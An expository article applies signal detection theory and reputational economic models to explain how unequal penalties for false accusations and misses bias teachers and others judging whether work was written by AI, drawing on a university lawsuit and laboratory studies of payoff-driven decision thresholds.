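# How unequal penalties for false alarms and misses bias people who judge whether something was made by an AI or a human

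## Two kinds of error, and who pays for them

People increasingly have to decide, without proof, whether a text, a picture or a conversation came from a human or an AI. Teachers face the question with essays, and editors with submissions. A judge can raise a false alarm by calling human work AI-made, or make a miss by accepting AI work as human. The two errors seldom have equal consequences for the judge. A teacher who wrongly accuses a student may have to face an appeals panel, but one who gives a chatbot's essay a B will probably never hear about the mistake. Unequal penalties can change how much evidence a judge wants before saying "AI" without changing how well the judge can tell AI work from human work. No published experiment appears to have varied the threat to a judge's reputation in an AI-or-human task, so part of the evidence comes from research on lie detection, radiology and forensic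 science.

### One essay, four possible outcomes

In November 2024 a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York handed in an essay for a world civilization course. The professor gave it a zero and reported the student for using AI. Turnitin, a program that estimates how much of a text a machine wrote, had scored the essay at 100%. According to Newsday, the professor also thought the essay did not sound like the student. The student denied using AI, and his parents ran the essay through two other detection programs, which put the chance of AI authorship at 0%. The university upheld the report and the student sued. On January 28, 2026, a state judge annulled the finding without ruling on who wrote the essay (Marber, 2026, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*). She faulted the university's procedure and relied on an email in which the professor had encouraged the student to contest the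 result.

Any verdict of this kind lands in one of four cells:

| | Judge says "AI" | Judge says "human" |
|---|---|---|
| **AI made the item** | Hit | Miss |
| **A human made the item** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The professor judged the work to be AI-made, which puts the case in the left-hand column. The student has always said he wrote it himself, which would put it in the lower row. The ruling cleared his record but did not establish who was right. Outside the laboratory, the truth often stays unknown, so nobody can count how many verdicts were wrong.

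### Evidence and cut-off

Researchers who know the truth about each item can go further by using signal detection theory. Its modern form grew out of statistics and the study of perception in the early 1950s. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists lie detection, jury decisions, medical diagnosis and factory inspection among the theory's uses. The "signal" is whatever the judge is looking for, which here is AI authorship.

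Suppose each essay gives the teacher an impression of how machine-like it is, and these impressions fall along a single scale. AI essays score higher on average, but some students write like chatbots and some chatbot essays seem human, so the scores form two overlapping bell curves. The teacher's verdict depends on two things, which Heeger calls information and criterion in *Signal Detection Theory*. Information is how far apart the curves are, and the criterion is the point on the scale above which the teacher says "AI".

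The hit rate is the share of the AI curve above the criterion, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the human curve above it. A teacher who moves the criterion up makes fewer false accusations but also catches less AI-written work. Moving it down does the reverse. The only way to catch more while accusing fewer innocent students is to reduce the overlap between the curves, which takes better evidence or a more skilled judge.

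Two formulas estimate these quantities from the observed rates. Both use z, which converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

- Sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- Criterion: c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, and a d′ of 0 means the judge cannot tell AI work from human work. The criterion, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the neutral point halfway between the peaks. It is positive when the judge is reluctant to say "AI" and negative when the judge is inclined to say it. Some papers drop the minus sign from the formula for c, which reverses this meaning. β expresses the same cut-off as a likelihood ratio, which is the height of the AI curve at that point divided by the height of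 the human curve.

Take two invented judges, each of whom reads 100 AI essays and 100 human ones.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant judge | 60% | 10% | 75% | 1.53 | +0.51 | 2.20 |
| Suspicious judge | 90% | 40% | 75% | 1.53 | −0.51 | 0.45 |

For the reluctant judge, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, which gives a d′ of 1.53 and a c of 0.51. The suspicious judge has the same d′ and a c of −0.51, so the two are equally good at telling AI writing from human writing. Both also judge 150 of the 200 essays correctly. A school that compared only their accuracy would miss that the reluctant judge accuses 10 innocent students and the suspicious judge accuses 40.

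Equally skilled people can also differ in accuracy. The entry on signal detection in the OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, gives the example of two people who try to recognize faces they have seen before. Both have a d′ of 2.0, which means they distinguish old faces from new ones equally well, but one scores 84% and the other scores 74% because the lower scorer says "old" too readily.

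Accuracy also depends on the base rate, the share of items that are AI-made. If the same two judges read 200 essays, of which only 20 came from a chatbot, the reluctant judge's accuracy rises to 87% and the suspicious judge's falls to 63%, though neither judge has changed. The reluctant judge is right in 12 of 30 accusations, and the suspicious judge in only 18 of 90.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows all the trade-offs available to one judge by plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off. The reluctant and the suspicious judge are at different points on the same curve, and a more skilled judge would have a higher curve. The area under the curve runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgment. It equals the probability that the judge would pick out the AI essay if shown one AI essay and one human essay side by side, which is about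 86% for both invented judges. Reluctance to accuse doesn't affect this side-by-side choice because it needs no cut-off.

Stanislaw and Todorov explain that the sensitivity measure is free of bias only if both curves are normal and equally wide. Researchers can check this with graded ratings, but not with yes-or-no verdicts alone. If chatbot essays resembled one another more than students' essays do, the widths would differ, and a change in cut-off could be mistaken for a change in skill.

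Caution can also make the calculation fail. A judge who never accuses an innocent student has a false-alarm rate of zero, and z(0) is minus infinity. Stanislaw and Todorov mention severe consequences for a false alarm as one reason such extreme rates occur. The usual fix is to count half an error instead of none, so zero false accusations among 25 human essays becomes a rate of 2%.

### The reputational penalty

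A reputational penalty is the loss of standing, career prospects or legal safety that a judge expects if an error becomes known. Whether the error becomes known matters a great deal, and false accusations can make the news. After the Adelphi ruling, Newsday named the professor and the official who had turned down the student's appeal, and reported that the family had spent a six-figure sum on legal costs. Local news also covered a University of Houston-Downtown student who got an F for supposed AI use overturned in October 2026 (Wallace, 2026, *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*). Teachers can also lose trust, which is the subject of *How AI Suspicions Are Undermining Student-Teacher Relationships* (Prothero, 2026). A similar news story about a teacher who wrongly accepted an essay as a student's own work is hard to imagine.

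Leaver's *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2007) models how such one-sided exposure can bias decisions. An official must be either tough or generous towards a firm. The firm knows which decision is right, while the official receives a private clue, which is more accurate if she is able. An outside evaluator, perhaps a future employer, tries to judge her ability. She cares about deciding well and, with some weight δ, about the evaluator's opinion of her. The firm announces that it will publicize any wrongly tough decision and keep quiet about the rest.

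Able officials still try to decide correctly, because the exposure lets them show their skill. Less able officials sometimes ignore their own clue and choose generosity, because nobody will hear about a generous mistake. They don't do this every time, because the evaluator would then take any tough decision as proof of ability, which would make toughness attractive again. Even so, generous decisions are too common, and the excess grows with δ.

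Leaver tested the idea on American utility regulators, reasoning that those with longer terms would worry less about their reputations. These regulators did review electricity rates more often when companies' costs were falling, which is when a review hurts the company. This fits the model, but it is indirect evidence of the regulators' motives.

The classroom is similar. An accused student knows who wrote the essay and has every reason to protest, while a student who got away with submitting a chatbot's essay has no reason to speak up. The model is about regulators, but if it also applies to teachers, we can infer that those least confident in their ability to recognize AI writing will be the most reluctant to accuse students.

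Which error brings the heavier penalty depends on the job. An editor who publishes a fabricated article suffers when readers find out, while a human author whose work the editor wrongly rejected may never learn why. That should make editors more suspicious. A radiologist, for whom the signal is a tumor, has most to fear from a miss that comes to light when the patient falls ill. A fingerprint examiner, for whom the signal is a match between two prints, has most to fear from a false alarm that helps convict the wrong person. So we can't predict a judge's bias from "fear of being wrong" without knowing which error has consequences for the judge.

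The direction of the bias can even reverse within one job. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe what they call a beta-shift cycle, in which an intelligence agency keeps changing its threshold for warnings without getting better at spotting threats. When critics attack the agency for missing a threat, it lowers the threshold. It then issues more false alarms and gets a reputation for them, so it raises the threshold again, which leads to the next miss.

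Embarrassment may be enough to shift a person's cut-off for reporting a word. People need a clearer stimulus before they report seeing a swear word than before they report a neutral one. Stanislaw and Todorov suggest that this could be because wrongly reporting a swear word is embarrassing, and that people may also be cautious because they do not expect swear words in a laboratory. Some psychologists instead took the effect as evidence of a mental defence against unpleasant material. The example mixes a social penalty with a low expected base rate, and the two can easily be confused in AI detection too.

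### Bias, insensitivity and miscalibration

NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025) describes a Maryland teacher who marked down a 17-year-old's assignment after a detection program showed a 30.76% probability of AI use. After a meeting with the girl's mother, the teacher no longer believed the girl had used AI. An Ohio teacher in the same story needs a higher score, more than 50% on his program, GPTZero, just to look further. He then checks how long the student spent writing and asks the student about it.

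One possible explanation is that the Maryland teacher had a low cut-off and was willing to act on weak evidence because a miss seemed worse than a false accusation. In signal detection theory, this is bias, measured by c or β. Another is poor sensitivity. If neither the teacher nor the program could tell this student's writing from a chatbot's, no choice of cut-off would have helped much.

The remaining explanation is miscalibration. A judge is well calibrated if, among the items given a 70% chance of being AI-made, about 70% are. GPTZero's chief executive told NPR that a score below 50% on his program means the text is more likely human. If the Maryland program worked the same way, a teacher who took a score of 30.76% as damning had misread the evidence, and may still have required strong evidence before accusing anyone.

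Miscalibration is common. In a typical study, people answer hard true-or-false questions, such as whether London has more inhabitants than Paris, and say how sure they are. Tetlock and Mellers report that people's average confidence is usually well above their share of right answers, and that weather forecasters are among the few groups to have been well calibrated. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analyzed over 60,000 judgments by national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. He found that the officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives.

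Verdicts alone are not enough to tell whether a judge is miscalibrated or has shifted their criterion. Suppose two teachers both decide to accuse a student only when they are 90% sure. One is well calibrated, but the other is right only 65% of the time when they feel 90% sure. The overconfident teacher will accuse more students, and their verdicts will look exactly like those of a calibrated teacher with a 65% threshold. To distinguish overconfidence from a lower threshold, researchers have to ask for probabilities and compare them with the truth.

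Poor sensitivity and response bias need different remedies. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Stanislaw and Todorov note that the usual cause is a change in response bias, so remedies aimed at failing sensitivity do not work. Likewise, a course on the signs of chatbot prose would do little for a teacher who already recognizes them but is afraid to say so.

### When a shifted criterion is a mistake

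We can't tell which of two cut-offs is better until we know how bad each kind of error is, so a c of +0.51 is not a fault in itself. In the earlier example, two invented judges each assess 200 essays, half of them AI-made. The reluctant judge makes 40 misses and 10 false alarms, and the suspicious judge makes 10 misses and 40 false alarms. If one false alarm is as bad as five misses, the reluctant judge does 90 units of harm and the suspicious judge does 210. If one miss is as bad as five false alarms, the totals swap.

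Stating how bad each kind of error is means making a value judgment. Turnitin told NPR that avoiding false accusations matters more than catching all AI writing. A researcher quoted by Newsday agreed that false accusations must be avoided, but also worried that students would learn they can use AI to get top grades without consequences. Forecasters have had a similar dispute. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) answered critics of their forecasting program by pointing out that the two sides want different things. Their program is meant to produce many hits with few false positives, while the critics want warnings of systemic risk even if many prove false.

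Losses also depend on what happens after the verdict. The Adelphi professor wrote to his student that he had expected the integrity office to review the file and reach its own decision. Instead, he said, the system seemed to hold the student responsible by default. Evidence that justifies asking colleagues for a second look may be much weaker than a formal finding requires, but Adelphi used one report for both.

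Finally, whether a cut-off is biased depends on whose losses are counted. A judge's private loss is the harm an error does to the judge, and the institutional loss is the harm it does to the school, the newspaper or the public. Suppose a school regards the two errors as equally bad, but a false accusation would hurt the teacher five times as much as a miss. The reluctant judge's cut-off then suits the teacher far better than the suspicious judge's, but from the school's point of view it is biased. An equally skilled judge with a c of zero would make about 44 errors in those 200 essays. The reluctant judge makes 50 errors, and 40 of them are missed chatbot essays.

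## How unequal penalties move the best threshold

A judge's best cut-off depends on how heavily each error is penalized, how common AI work is, and how well the judge can tell it from human work. Signal detection theory has a standard formula that combines these three factors. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, use it to study why people with anxiety or depression are often biased away from the better-rewarded answer. The formula applies equally well to a teacher who is judging student work and is afraid of an appeals panel.

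### From losses to a threshold

Take a teacher who has read an essay and puts the probability that a chatbot wrote it at p. If she says "AI", she is wrong with probability 1 − p, so her expected loss is (1 − p) × L_FA, where L_FA is what a false alarm costs. If she says "human", her expected loss is p × L_miss. Saying "AI" is at least as good a bet when

(1 − p) × L_FA ≤ p × L_miss

Solving for p gives the decision threshold, the lowest probability at which she should say "AI":

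t = L_FA / (L_FA + L_miss)

If the two errors are equally bad, t is 50%. If a false alarm is five times as bad as a miss, t is 83%, and if it is nine times as bad, t is 90%. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, t drops to 10%. Only the ratio of the two penalties affects t, so a school that doubles the penalty for every kind of mistake gives its teachers a reason to read more carefully but not to accuse less often.

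A "loss" here is the difference in value between being right and being wrong. L_FA is the value of a correct rejection minus the value of a false alarm, and L_miss is the value of a hit minus the value of a miss. The difference matters because even a correct accusation can be unpleasant. A student who did use a chatbot may appeal, and the teacher has to write the report and sit through the hearing. If every accusation, right or wrong, lowers the value of the outcome to the teacher by k, the threshold becomes (L_FA + k) / (L_FA + L_miss). With both losses at 10 units and k at 4, the threshold is 70% instead of 50%. If k is larger than L_miss, the teacher is better off not accusing, even when she is certain the student used a chatbot.

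The probability p mixes two things, the base rate and the evidence in the essay itself. Bayes' rule separates them. The odds of AI authorship after reading equal the odds before reading multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. The teacher should say "AI" once the odds after reading reach L_FA/L_miss, so the best β (marked with an asterisk) is

β* = [P(human)/P(AI)] × [L_FA/L_miss]

Rarity and penalty are interchangeable in this formula. If nine essays in ten are human and the two errors are equally bad, β* is 9. It is also 9 if half the essays are human and a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss. If nine in ten are human and a false alarm is nine times as bad, β* is 81. Someone who sees only a teacher's verdicts can't tell whether the teacher fears false alarms or thinks cheating is rare. The threshold t doesn't change with the base rate, because p already includes it. A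 teacher who raises t from 90% to 99% because few students cheat is counting the base rate twice.

The last step turns β* into a position on the scale of evidence. If both curves are normal and equally wide, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio rises in a straight line. At a distance x above the neutral point, it equals d′ × x. It therefore reaches ln β* at

c* = ln β*/d′

The formula for the best cut-off divides by sensitivity, so the same penalties require a larger shift from a judge who has trouble telling AI work from human work. When a judge sees the difference clearly, the likelihood ratio rises steeply, and a small shift is enough even if the penalty is harsh.

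### One penalty, three judges

Suppose half the essays are AI-made and the penalty for a false alarm is nine times the penalty for a miss. Then β* is 9 and ln β* is 2.20. Here is the best that judges of different skill can do.

| d′ | c* | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Hit rate if both errors cost the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 | 4% | 0.4% | 69% |
| 2 | 1.10 | 46% | 1.8% | 84% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 78% | 1.3% | 93% |

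With the penalty, the weakest judge catches only 4 in every 100 chatbot essays, down from 69. The strongest judge still catches 78.

It makes sense for the weak judge to say "AI" so rarely. Suppose a miss does one unit of harm and a false alarm does nine, and each judge sees 100 AI essays and 100 human ones. Someone who never says "AI" does 100 units of harm. With the best possible cut-offs, the weak judge does about 99, the middle judge 70 and the strong judge 34. The weak judge's opinion is therefore worth almost nothing under these penalties, and encouraging that judge to say "AI" more often would increase the harm.

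The weak judge also has the lowest false-alarm rate of the three, at 0.4%, so a school that rated its staff by the number of upheld complaints would rank this judge first.

If AI essays are also rare, say one in ten, β* rises to 81. At that threshold, the strong judge's hit rate falls to 51% and the middle judge's to 12%. The weak judge would catch about one AI essay in 20,000, so in practice that judge should never accuse anyone.

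### Judges close to chance

As d′ approaches zero, c* grows without limit unless β* is exactly 1. In the extreme case, d′ is zero and the judge can't tell the two kinds apart at all. If the judge earns a dollar for each correct verdict and the base rates are equal, "AI" and "human" both earn 50 cents on average. If each false accusation also costs the judge one cent, "AI" is worth 49.5 cents and "human" is still worth 50, so the judge should say "human" every time.

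A little skill doesn't change this much. If a false alarm is just 10% worse than a miss, a judge with a d′ of 2 should say "AI" for 49 items in 100 instead of 50, but a judge with a d′ of 0.1 should say it for only 17. The less skilled judge's accuracy then falls from 52% to 51%, a drop too small for a supervisor to notice.

A strong lean in a very hard task is therefore poor evidence of strong fear. It could come from a trivial social penalty or from a belief that the base rate is slightly off 50%. If the judge with a d′ of 0.1 thought that 52% of the items were AI-made, that belief would cancel most of the effect of the 10% penalty.

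### The judge's losses and the institution's

The best cut-off depends on whose losses go into the formula. Suppose the school regards the two errors as equally bad, while the teacher privately faces the 9:1 ratio. The school then wants every judge to use a c of zero. Judges who instead use the cut-off that best protects themselves make more errors, and the increase is largest for the weakest judge. Over 200 essays, half of them AI-made, errors rise from 62 to 96 for the weak judge, from 32 to 56 for the middle judge, and from 13 to 23 for the strong judge.

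Most teachers presumably care about the school's losses as well as their own, so the two add up. If a teacher feels one unit of regret on the school's behalf for either error, and expects a false accusation to bring eight more units of trouble for themselves, their penalties for a false accusation and a miss have a ratio of 9:1.

Leaver's model of regulators combines public spirit and reputation in a similar way, but reputation biases her officials' decisions only when they give it more than a critical weight. Her officials receive one of two clues, and a slight worry about reputation isn't enough to make any of them act against a clue. With the bell curves, the evidence is graded, so there are always borderline essays, and even a slight worry changes the verdict on some of them.

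The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer from a judge's cut-off how much worse they consider one error than the other. The invented reluctant judge described earlier had a β of 2.20. With equal base rates, that is the ideal cut-off for someone who thinks a false alarm is 2.2 times as bad as a miss. But this inference requires that the judge knows the base rate and is following the rule, and people in experiments often shift their cut-offs less than they should.

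### Errors that nobody discovers

Even when the penalties for false alarms and misses are equal, a judge's expected losses can differ, because a judge is penalized only if someone discovers the mistake. The expected loss from an error is the penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery. Suppose the penalty for any proven error is $1,000, and 90% of false alarms are discovered but only 10% of misses are. A false alarm then costs the judge $900 on average, and a miss costs $100. The judge minimizes expected loss by calling something AI-made only when the probability that it is exceeds 90%, the same threshold as if the school had declared false alarms nine times as bad as misses.

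The 90% and 10% figures are invented. Real discovery rates for AI verdicts are hard to get because an undiscovered miss leaves no record.

Prendergast (2003) built a theory of public administration on this asymmetry in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*. An official decides whether to give a benefit to a client, who knows whether he deserves it but wants it either way. In one of Prendergast's examples, a lazy student values an A as much as a hard-working student does. Clients complain when they are wrongly refused but not when they are wrongly favored. The official loses something only if an investigation finds that she was wrong.

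Let q be the probability that her information is correct, and suppose it tells her to refuse. If she refuses, she gets into trouble when she is wrong and the complaint leads to an investigation. If she gives in, she gets into trouble when her information was right and someone happens to check a case that nobody complained about. She will refuse honestly only if

(1 − q) × (chance of investigation after a complaint) ≤ q × (chance of investigation without one)

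With chances of 0.9 and 0.1, this requires q to be at least 0.9, which is the same threshold as before.

Prendergast then asks what happens if the official's superiors investigate wherever it is most worthwhile. In one version of his model, where the cost of checking rises with the square of how often they check, they look into every complaint and check uncontested approvals at a rate equal to the official's chance of error. If an official who is right 80% of the time refuses, her risk of being caught in a mistake is 20%. If she gives in, it is 80% of 20%, or 16%. For an official who is right 95% of the time, the risks are 5% and 4.75%. Giving in is slightly safer however able the official is, so investigating where mistakes are most likely, though it seems reasonable, teaches officials to avoid complaints. Prendergast's solution is to change the payoffs by ignoring some valid complaints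 and checking more uncontested cases.

He also expects nervous officials to take too long to decide, because waiting brings more evidence and makes a refusal safer. A teacher who asks for drafts, then for the document's editing history, then for a meeting may be delaying for the same reason.

This model fits AI authorship imperfectly. Prendergast assumes that an investigation always finds the truth, and he deliberately leaves out nuisance complaints from people who know that the official was right. With a disputed essay, a panel may be unable to establish the truth. A student who did use a chatbot can protest as strongly as an innocent one and has some chance of winning. Correct accusations therefore carry a penalty too, the k of the earlier formula, which pushes the threshold higher than the discovery rates alone would.

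Leaver found that the bias disappears if outsiders learn about every mistake or about none. Secrecy works because an official whose errors stay hidden has no reputation to protect. If the interest group in her model exposed only generous mistakes, officials would become too tough.

The best threshold also depends on how much outsiders infer from an error. *Endogenous Vindication* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) models an expert who can certify something for one client after another, with results that depend partly on each client's effort. When effort becomes easier, clients try harder, so a failure is stronger evidence about the expert, who may then refuse to certify anything again. If that carries over to AI detection, better tools could make some judges less willing to give a verdict. A teacher who wrongly accuses a student today can plead that nobody can really tell, but that excuse will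 become less convincing as detection improves.

### Judges who want to look able

So far, we have assumed that the judge fears one error more than the other. Some economists instead assume that experts want to look competent and don't mind which error they make. That motive often leads to a different bias.

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argued that managers sometimes copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. This wastes information, but it can be rational for managers who worry about their reputation in the labor market. In their model, two managers decide in turn, and each is either smart or dumb but doesn't know which. Smart managers receive real information that tends to agree, while dumb managers receive noise, so a second manager who contradicts the first makes both look dumb.

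Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that a strong enough prior expectation will produce the copying whether or not smart managers agree with one another. Their later paper *Reputational cheap talk* (2006) gives the general model, in which an expert gets a private clue and makes a report. An evaluator then learns the truth, whatever the expert said, and revises their opinion of the expert's ability.

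In the simplest version, the clue points to one of two answers. Being right improves the expert's reputation and being wrong damages it, by the same amounts for either answer, so the expert gives the answer more likely to be right. The expert reports the clue honestly only if neither answer's prior probability exceeds the expert's accuracy. For example, a reader's clues might be right 70% of the time in a school where 80% of essays are human-written. Even when a clue points to "AI", the probability of AI authorship is only 37%, so she says "human" whichever way the clue points. In a school where 80% of essays come from chatbots, she would say "AI" about every essay.

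Her verdicts are as accurate as yes-or-no answers can be in that situation, but the school doesn't learn the probabilities behind them. One clue implies a 37% chance that an essay is AI-made, and the opposite clue implies a 10% chance. The first essay deserves a closer look than the second, but the school hears "human" in both cases.

With graded clues, Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that complete honesty is almost never an equilibrium, and they stress that "there is no set direction" in which experts want to deviate. In their main examples, experts shade their reports towards what people already expect, since an extreme report looks like the product of a bad clue. In a companion paper, *Professional advice* (2006), they show that under one common form of evidence the expert can convey at most two distinct messages. The evaluator then learns which way the evidence points but not how strong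 it is, or learns nothing if the prior is lopsided enough.

The same paper extends the model to a series of experts who hear one another's reports. Early reports are informative, but eventually opinion becomes so one-sided that every later expert agrees with it regardless of their own clue, and the group stops learning before it reaches certainty. This can happen as early as the second expert. Suppose 60% of a batch of essays are AI-made and two readers are each right 70% of the time. If the first reader says "AI", the probability that the essay is AI-made rises to 78%. If the second reader's own clue points to "human", the probability falls back to 60%, so the second reader still says "AI". If a school shows the second reader the first verdict, the second verdict may therefore add no information.

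Other assumptions produce other biases. Experts who know their own ability may exaggerate, because more able people hold more extreme beliefs and an expert can imitate them by sounding sure. Leaver cites work by Levy in which decision-makers who can ask for advice go against it to show that they didn't need it. In *Reputational cheap talk*, adding rivals doesn't change each expert's incentives as long as their clues are independent and there is no winner-take-all prize. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), by contrast, finds that comparing two chatbots can lead the better-informed one to report truthfully.

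For AI detection, the most important difference between these models and those of Prendergast and Leaver is who learns the truth. If the truth always comes out, judges who care about their reputation usually lean towards whichever answer is expected. If only false accusations come out, they lean towards "human" even when they expect a lot of AI work. Both pressures favour "human" in a class where everyone expects honest students, so they can't be separated there, but where everyone expects students to use chatbots, the first favours "AI" and the second still favours "human".

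An experiment could use that conflict by having people judge the same mix of items, once anonymously and once under their own names. If most items are AI-made, a wish to look competent should make named judges more willing to say "AI", and fear of a publicized false accusation should make them less willing. The anonymous condition is essential because the base rate shifts everyone's cut-off, even when no reputation is at stake. Asking for probabilities would also help, since a judge can adjust a probability slightly without changing a yes-or-no verdict.

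### How far to trust the formula

Using the threshold t requires only that the judge's probabilities are right and the losses are known, but the losses are harder to know than it sounds. Suppose 19 in 20 false accusations cause a teacher the same loss as a miss, but the twentieth leads to a lawsuit and a loss 161 times as large. The average loss from a false accusation is then nine times the loss from a miss, so t is 90%, although a teacher could work for years without seeing any reason for such caution. A teacher who has never faced a lawsuit will probably set t too low, but may set it too high after reading about one in the news.

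A loss nine times as large may also feel less than nine times as bad. Locke and Robinson describe a common way to model this for rewards by raising each value to a power between 0 and 1. If reputational losses work the same way and the power is one half, a 9:1 ratio of losses feels like 3:1, and the threshold falls from 90% to 75%.

A judge also needs to know the base rate and their own sensitivity to find c*, and overestimating that sensitivity can do more harm than accusing no one. For example, if the weak judge with a d′ of 1 believes that their d′ is 2, they will set the cut-off under the 9:1 penalty at 1.10 instead of 2.20. They will then catch 27% of AI essays and accuse 5.5% of the human authors. On the earlier scale, this causes 122 units of harm, compared with 100 if they had accused no one.

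The evidence also has to stay the same. A teacher who learned to recognize one year's chatbots has a cut-off suited to those chatbots. Suppose this teacher had a d′ of 2 and the ideal cut-off for a 9:1 penalty, and then new chatbots moved the AI curve halfway towards the human one. If the cut-off stays where it was, the hit rate falls from 46% to 14%, and the total harm rises to about 102, again slightly worse than never accusing anyone. The false-alarm rate remains 1.8%, so complaints about wrongful accusations would not alert the teacher to the change.

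Finally, c* assumes that the two curves are equally wide, which *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* describes as a feature of "simple models". If chatbot essays are more uniform than students' essays, a single cut-off is no longer ideal. Suppose the peaks are two standard deviations of the human curve apart and the AI curve is half as wide. With a 9:1 penalty and equal base rates, the judge should still say "AI" only when the probability of AI authorship is at least 90%, but this is now true only for scores between 1.8 and 3.5 standard deviations above the human average. Above about 4.2, the author is more likely to be an unusual student than a chatbot, because AI essays vary too little to score that high often. With both cut-offs, the judge can catch 66% of AI essays while accusing 3.7% of the human authors.

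## What paid laboratory judges do when payoffs are unequal

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the penalty for each error and knows the right answer every time, so researchers can calculate the best cut-off and compare it with the one people use. The tasks in this section don't involve AI. People compare clouds of dots, judge tilted patterns or try to recognize faces. They nearly always move their cut-off in the right direction, but usually not far enough, which psychologists call conservatism.

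### Shifts that fall short

In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) showed 319 online participants two squares for 300 milliseconds, one with 100 white dots and the other with 85, and asked which had more. Before or after some of the displays, a cue indicated that a correct answer would earn three points on one side but only one on the other. In other blocks, the cue indicated that one side was three times more likely to be right. Another block had no cue, and participants rated their confidence as high if they thought their chance of being right was at least 75%. Points counted towards a cash bonus, and participants weren't told whether individual answers were correct.

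Under all three instructions, someone who wants to earn as much as possible should choose the less favored side only when at least 75% sure of it, which puts the best cut-off (ln 3)/d′ from the neutral point. After exclusions, the main comparison of shifts included 197 to 229 people per condition. The table gives the median distance from neutral for each direction of shift.

| Instruction | Cut-off used | Best cut-off | Share of the best shift |
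|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, cue before the dots | 0.19 and 0.23 | 0.69 and 0.67 | 28–34% |
| Reward, cue after the dots | 0.30 and 0.23 | 0.73 and 0.74 | 31–41% |
| Likelihood, cue before the dots | 0.58 and 0.55 | 0.76 and 0.79 | 70–76% |
| Likelihood, cue after the dots | 0.75 and 0.67 | 0.95 and 0.91 | 74–79% |
| Confidence rating | 0.73 and 0.82 | 2.00 and 2.22 | 37% |

Every cut-off shifted less than it should have, and unequal rewards moved people much less than unequal likelihoods did. In the reward rows, people set their cut-offs as if the better-paid answer were worth about one and a half times as much as the other, when it was worth three times as much. They required roughly 60% certainty before choosing the lower-paid answer, whereas the best cut-off required 75%.

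The likelihood rows are less clear. People were told the odds were three to one that the cue was right, but it was right only 66% of the time, because the experimenters wanted enough trials on which it was wrong. At the true odds, the best cut-offs would have been about 0.46 to 0.57, and people's cut-offs were slightly more extreme. They fell short only of the best cut-offs for the stated odds. The confidence row is also hard to interpret, since its best cut-offs imply a much lower sensitivity than those in the other rows. The reward rows have neither problem, and they are the closest to the situation of a judge who faces unequal penalties.

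The shortfall for base rates does appear in other work. In *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* (2025), Fazioli, Hadad and colleagues told 83 adults, 34 of them autistic, how common each of two categories of tilted pattern would be. Participants also bet small sums on the next pattern, and their bets confirmed that they had taken in the base rates. As the patterns became fainter, both groups relied more on the base rates, as they should, but fell further short of the ideal. Some of that widening gap is arithmetic, because the best cut-off moves further from neutral as sensitivity falls, and a person with very poor evidence can be far from the best cut-off without losing much.

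*Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making* reports the same pattern in individuals. Four of the five participants shifted towards the better-rewarded answer, but by too little, especially at short delays. The fifth ignored the rewards.

Mood may also affect how people respond to unequal payoffs. Locke and Robinson reanalyzed an experiment in which correctly identifying a high tone paid four times as much as correctly identifying a low one. The best cut-off was −0.4, with negative numbers meaning a readiness to say "high". People without symptoms averaged −0.13. Those with anxiety or low mood averaged 0.05, so as a group they did not lean towards the better-paid answer. These estimates are rough because the tones were easy to tell apart and people made few errors.

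These results make it harder to infer from a judge's verdicts how bad they consider each kind of error. A teacher who considers a false accusation three times as bad as a miss might judge as if it were only one and a half times as bad, if she behaves like the people in the dot experiment.

### Errors that people were warned about and paid to avoid

When judges can barely tell the two kinds of item apart, even a modest penalty should make them give the safer answer every time. Kantner, Vettel and Miller (2015), in *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, tested whether people do this. Students studied 70 computer-generated people and then tried to pick them out from others who looked very similar. The signal is a person the student has seen before. Average d′ was about 0.13, so the students were close to guessing.

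In one version, the students imagined that they were on a security patrol and that the people they had studied were suspicious. In some blocks, calling someone suspicious meant a search and a few questions, and the instructions stressed that no suspicious person should get through. In other blocks, it meant the person would be hunted down and probably injured, and the instructions stressed that no innocent person should suffer this. Kantner and colleagues told students which answer to give when unsure, and used the term "critical error" for the mistake students were warned against in each block.

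The 112 students in the first experiment shifted in the right direction but kept making critical errors. Without feedback, they sent the hunters after 39% of the innocent people, and in the other blocks they let 31% of the suspicious people go. Reprimands after each critical error reduced the false alarms but made the misses about ten percentage points more common, apparently because students learned from the feedback that only 30% of the people were suspicious. They seem to have used that information to be right more often, even though their instructions were to worry about misses. The effect disappeared in a second experiment, in which half the people were suspicious.

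The second experiment, with 234 students, also included a version with real money and no story. Students earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 20 cents for each critical error, and lost nothing for the other kind of error. They still made critical errors about 30% of the time when such errors were possible without feedback, and about 20% with feedback. Their cut-offs were generally no more extreme than in the version with no money, in which students knew only that 70% or 30% of the people were familiar.

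In blocks that penalized false alarms, someone who said "new" every time would have earned an average of 5 cents per picture. The students' error rates imply that they earned about 2 cents per picture without feedback, or around $4 less over the 140 pictures in the test.

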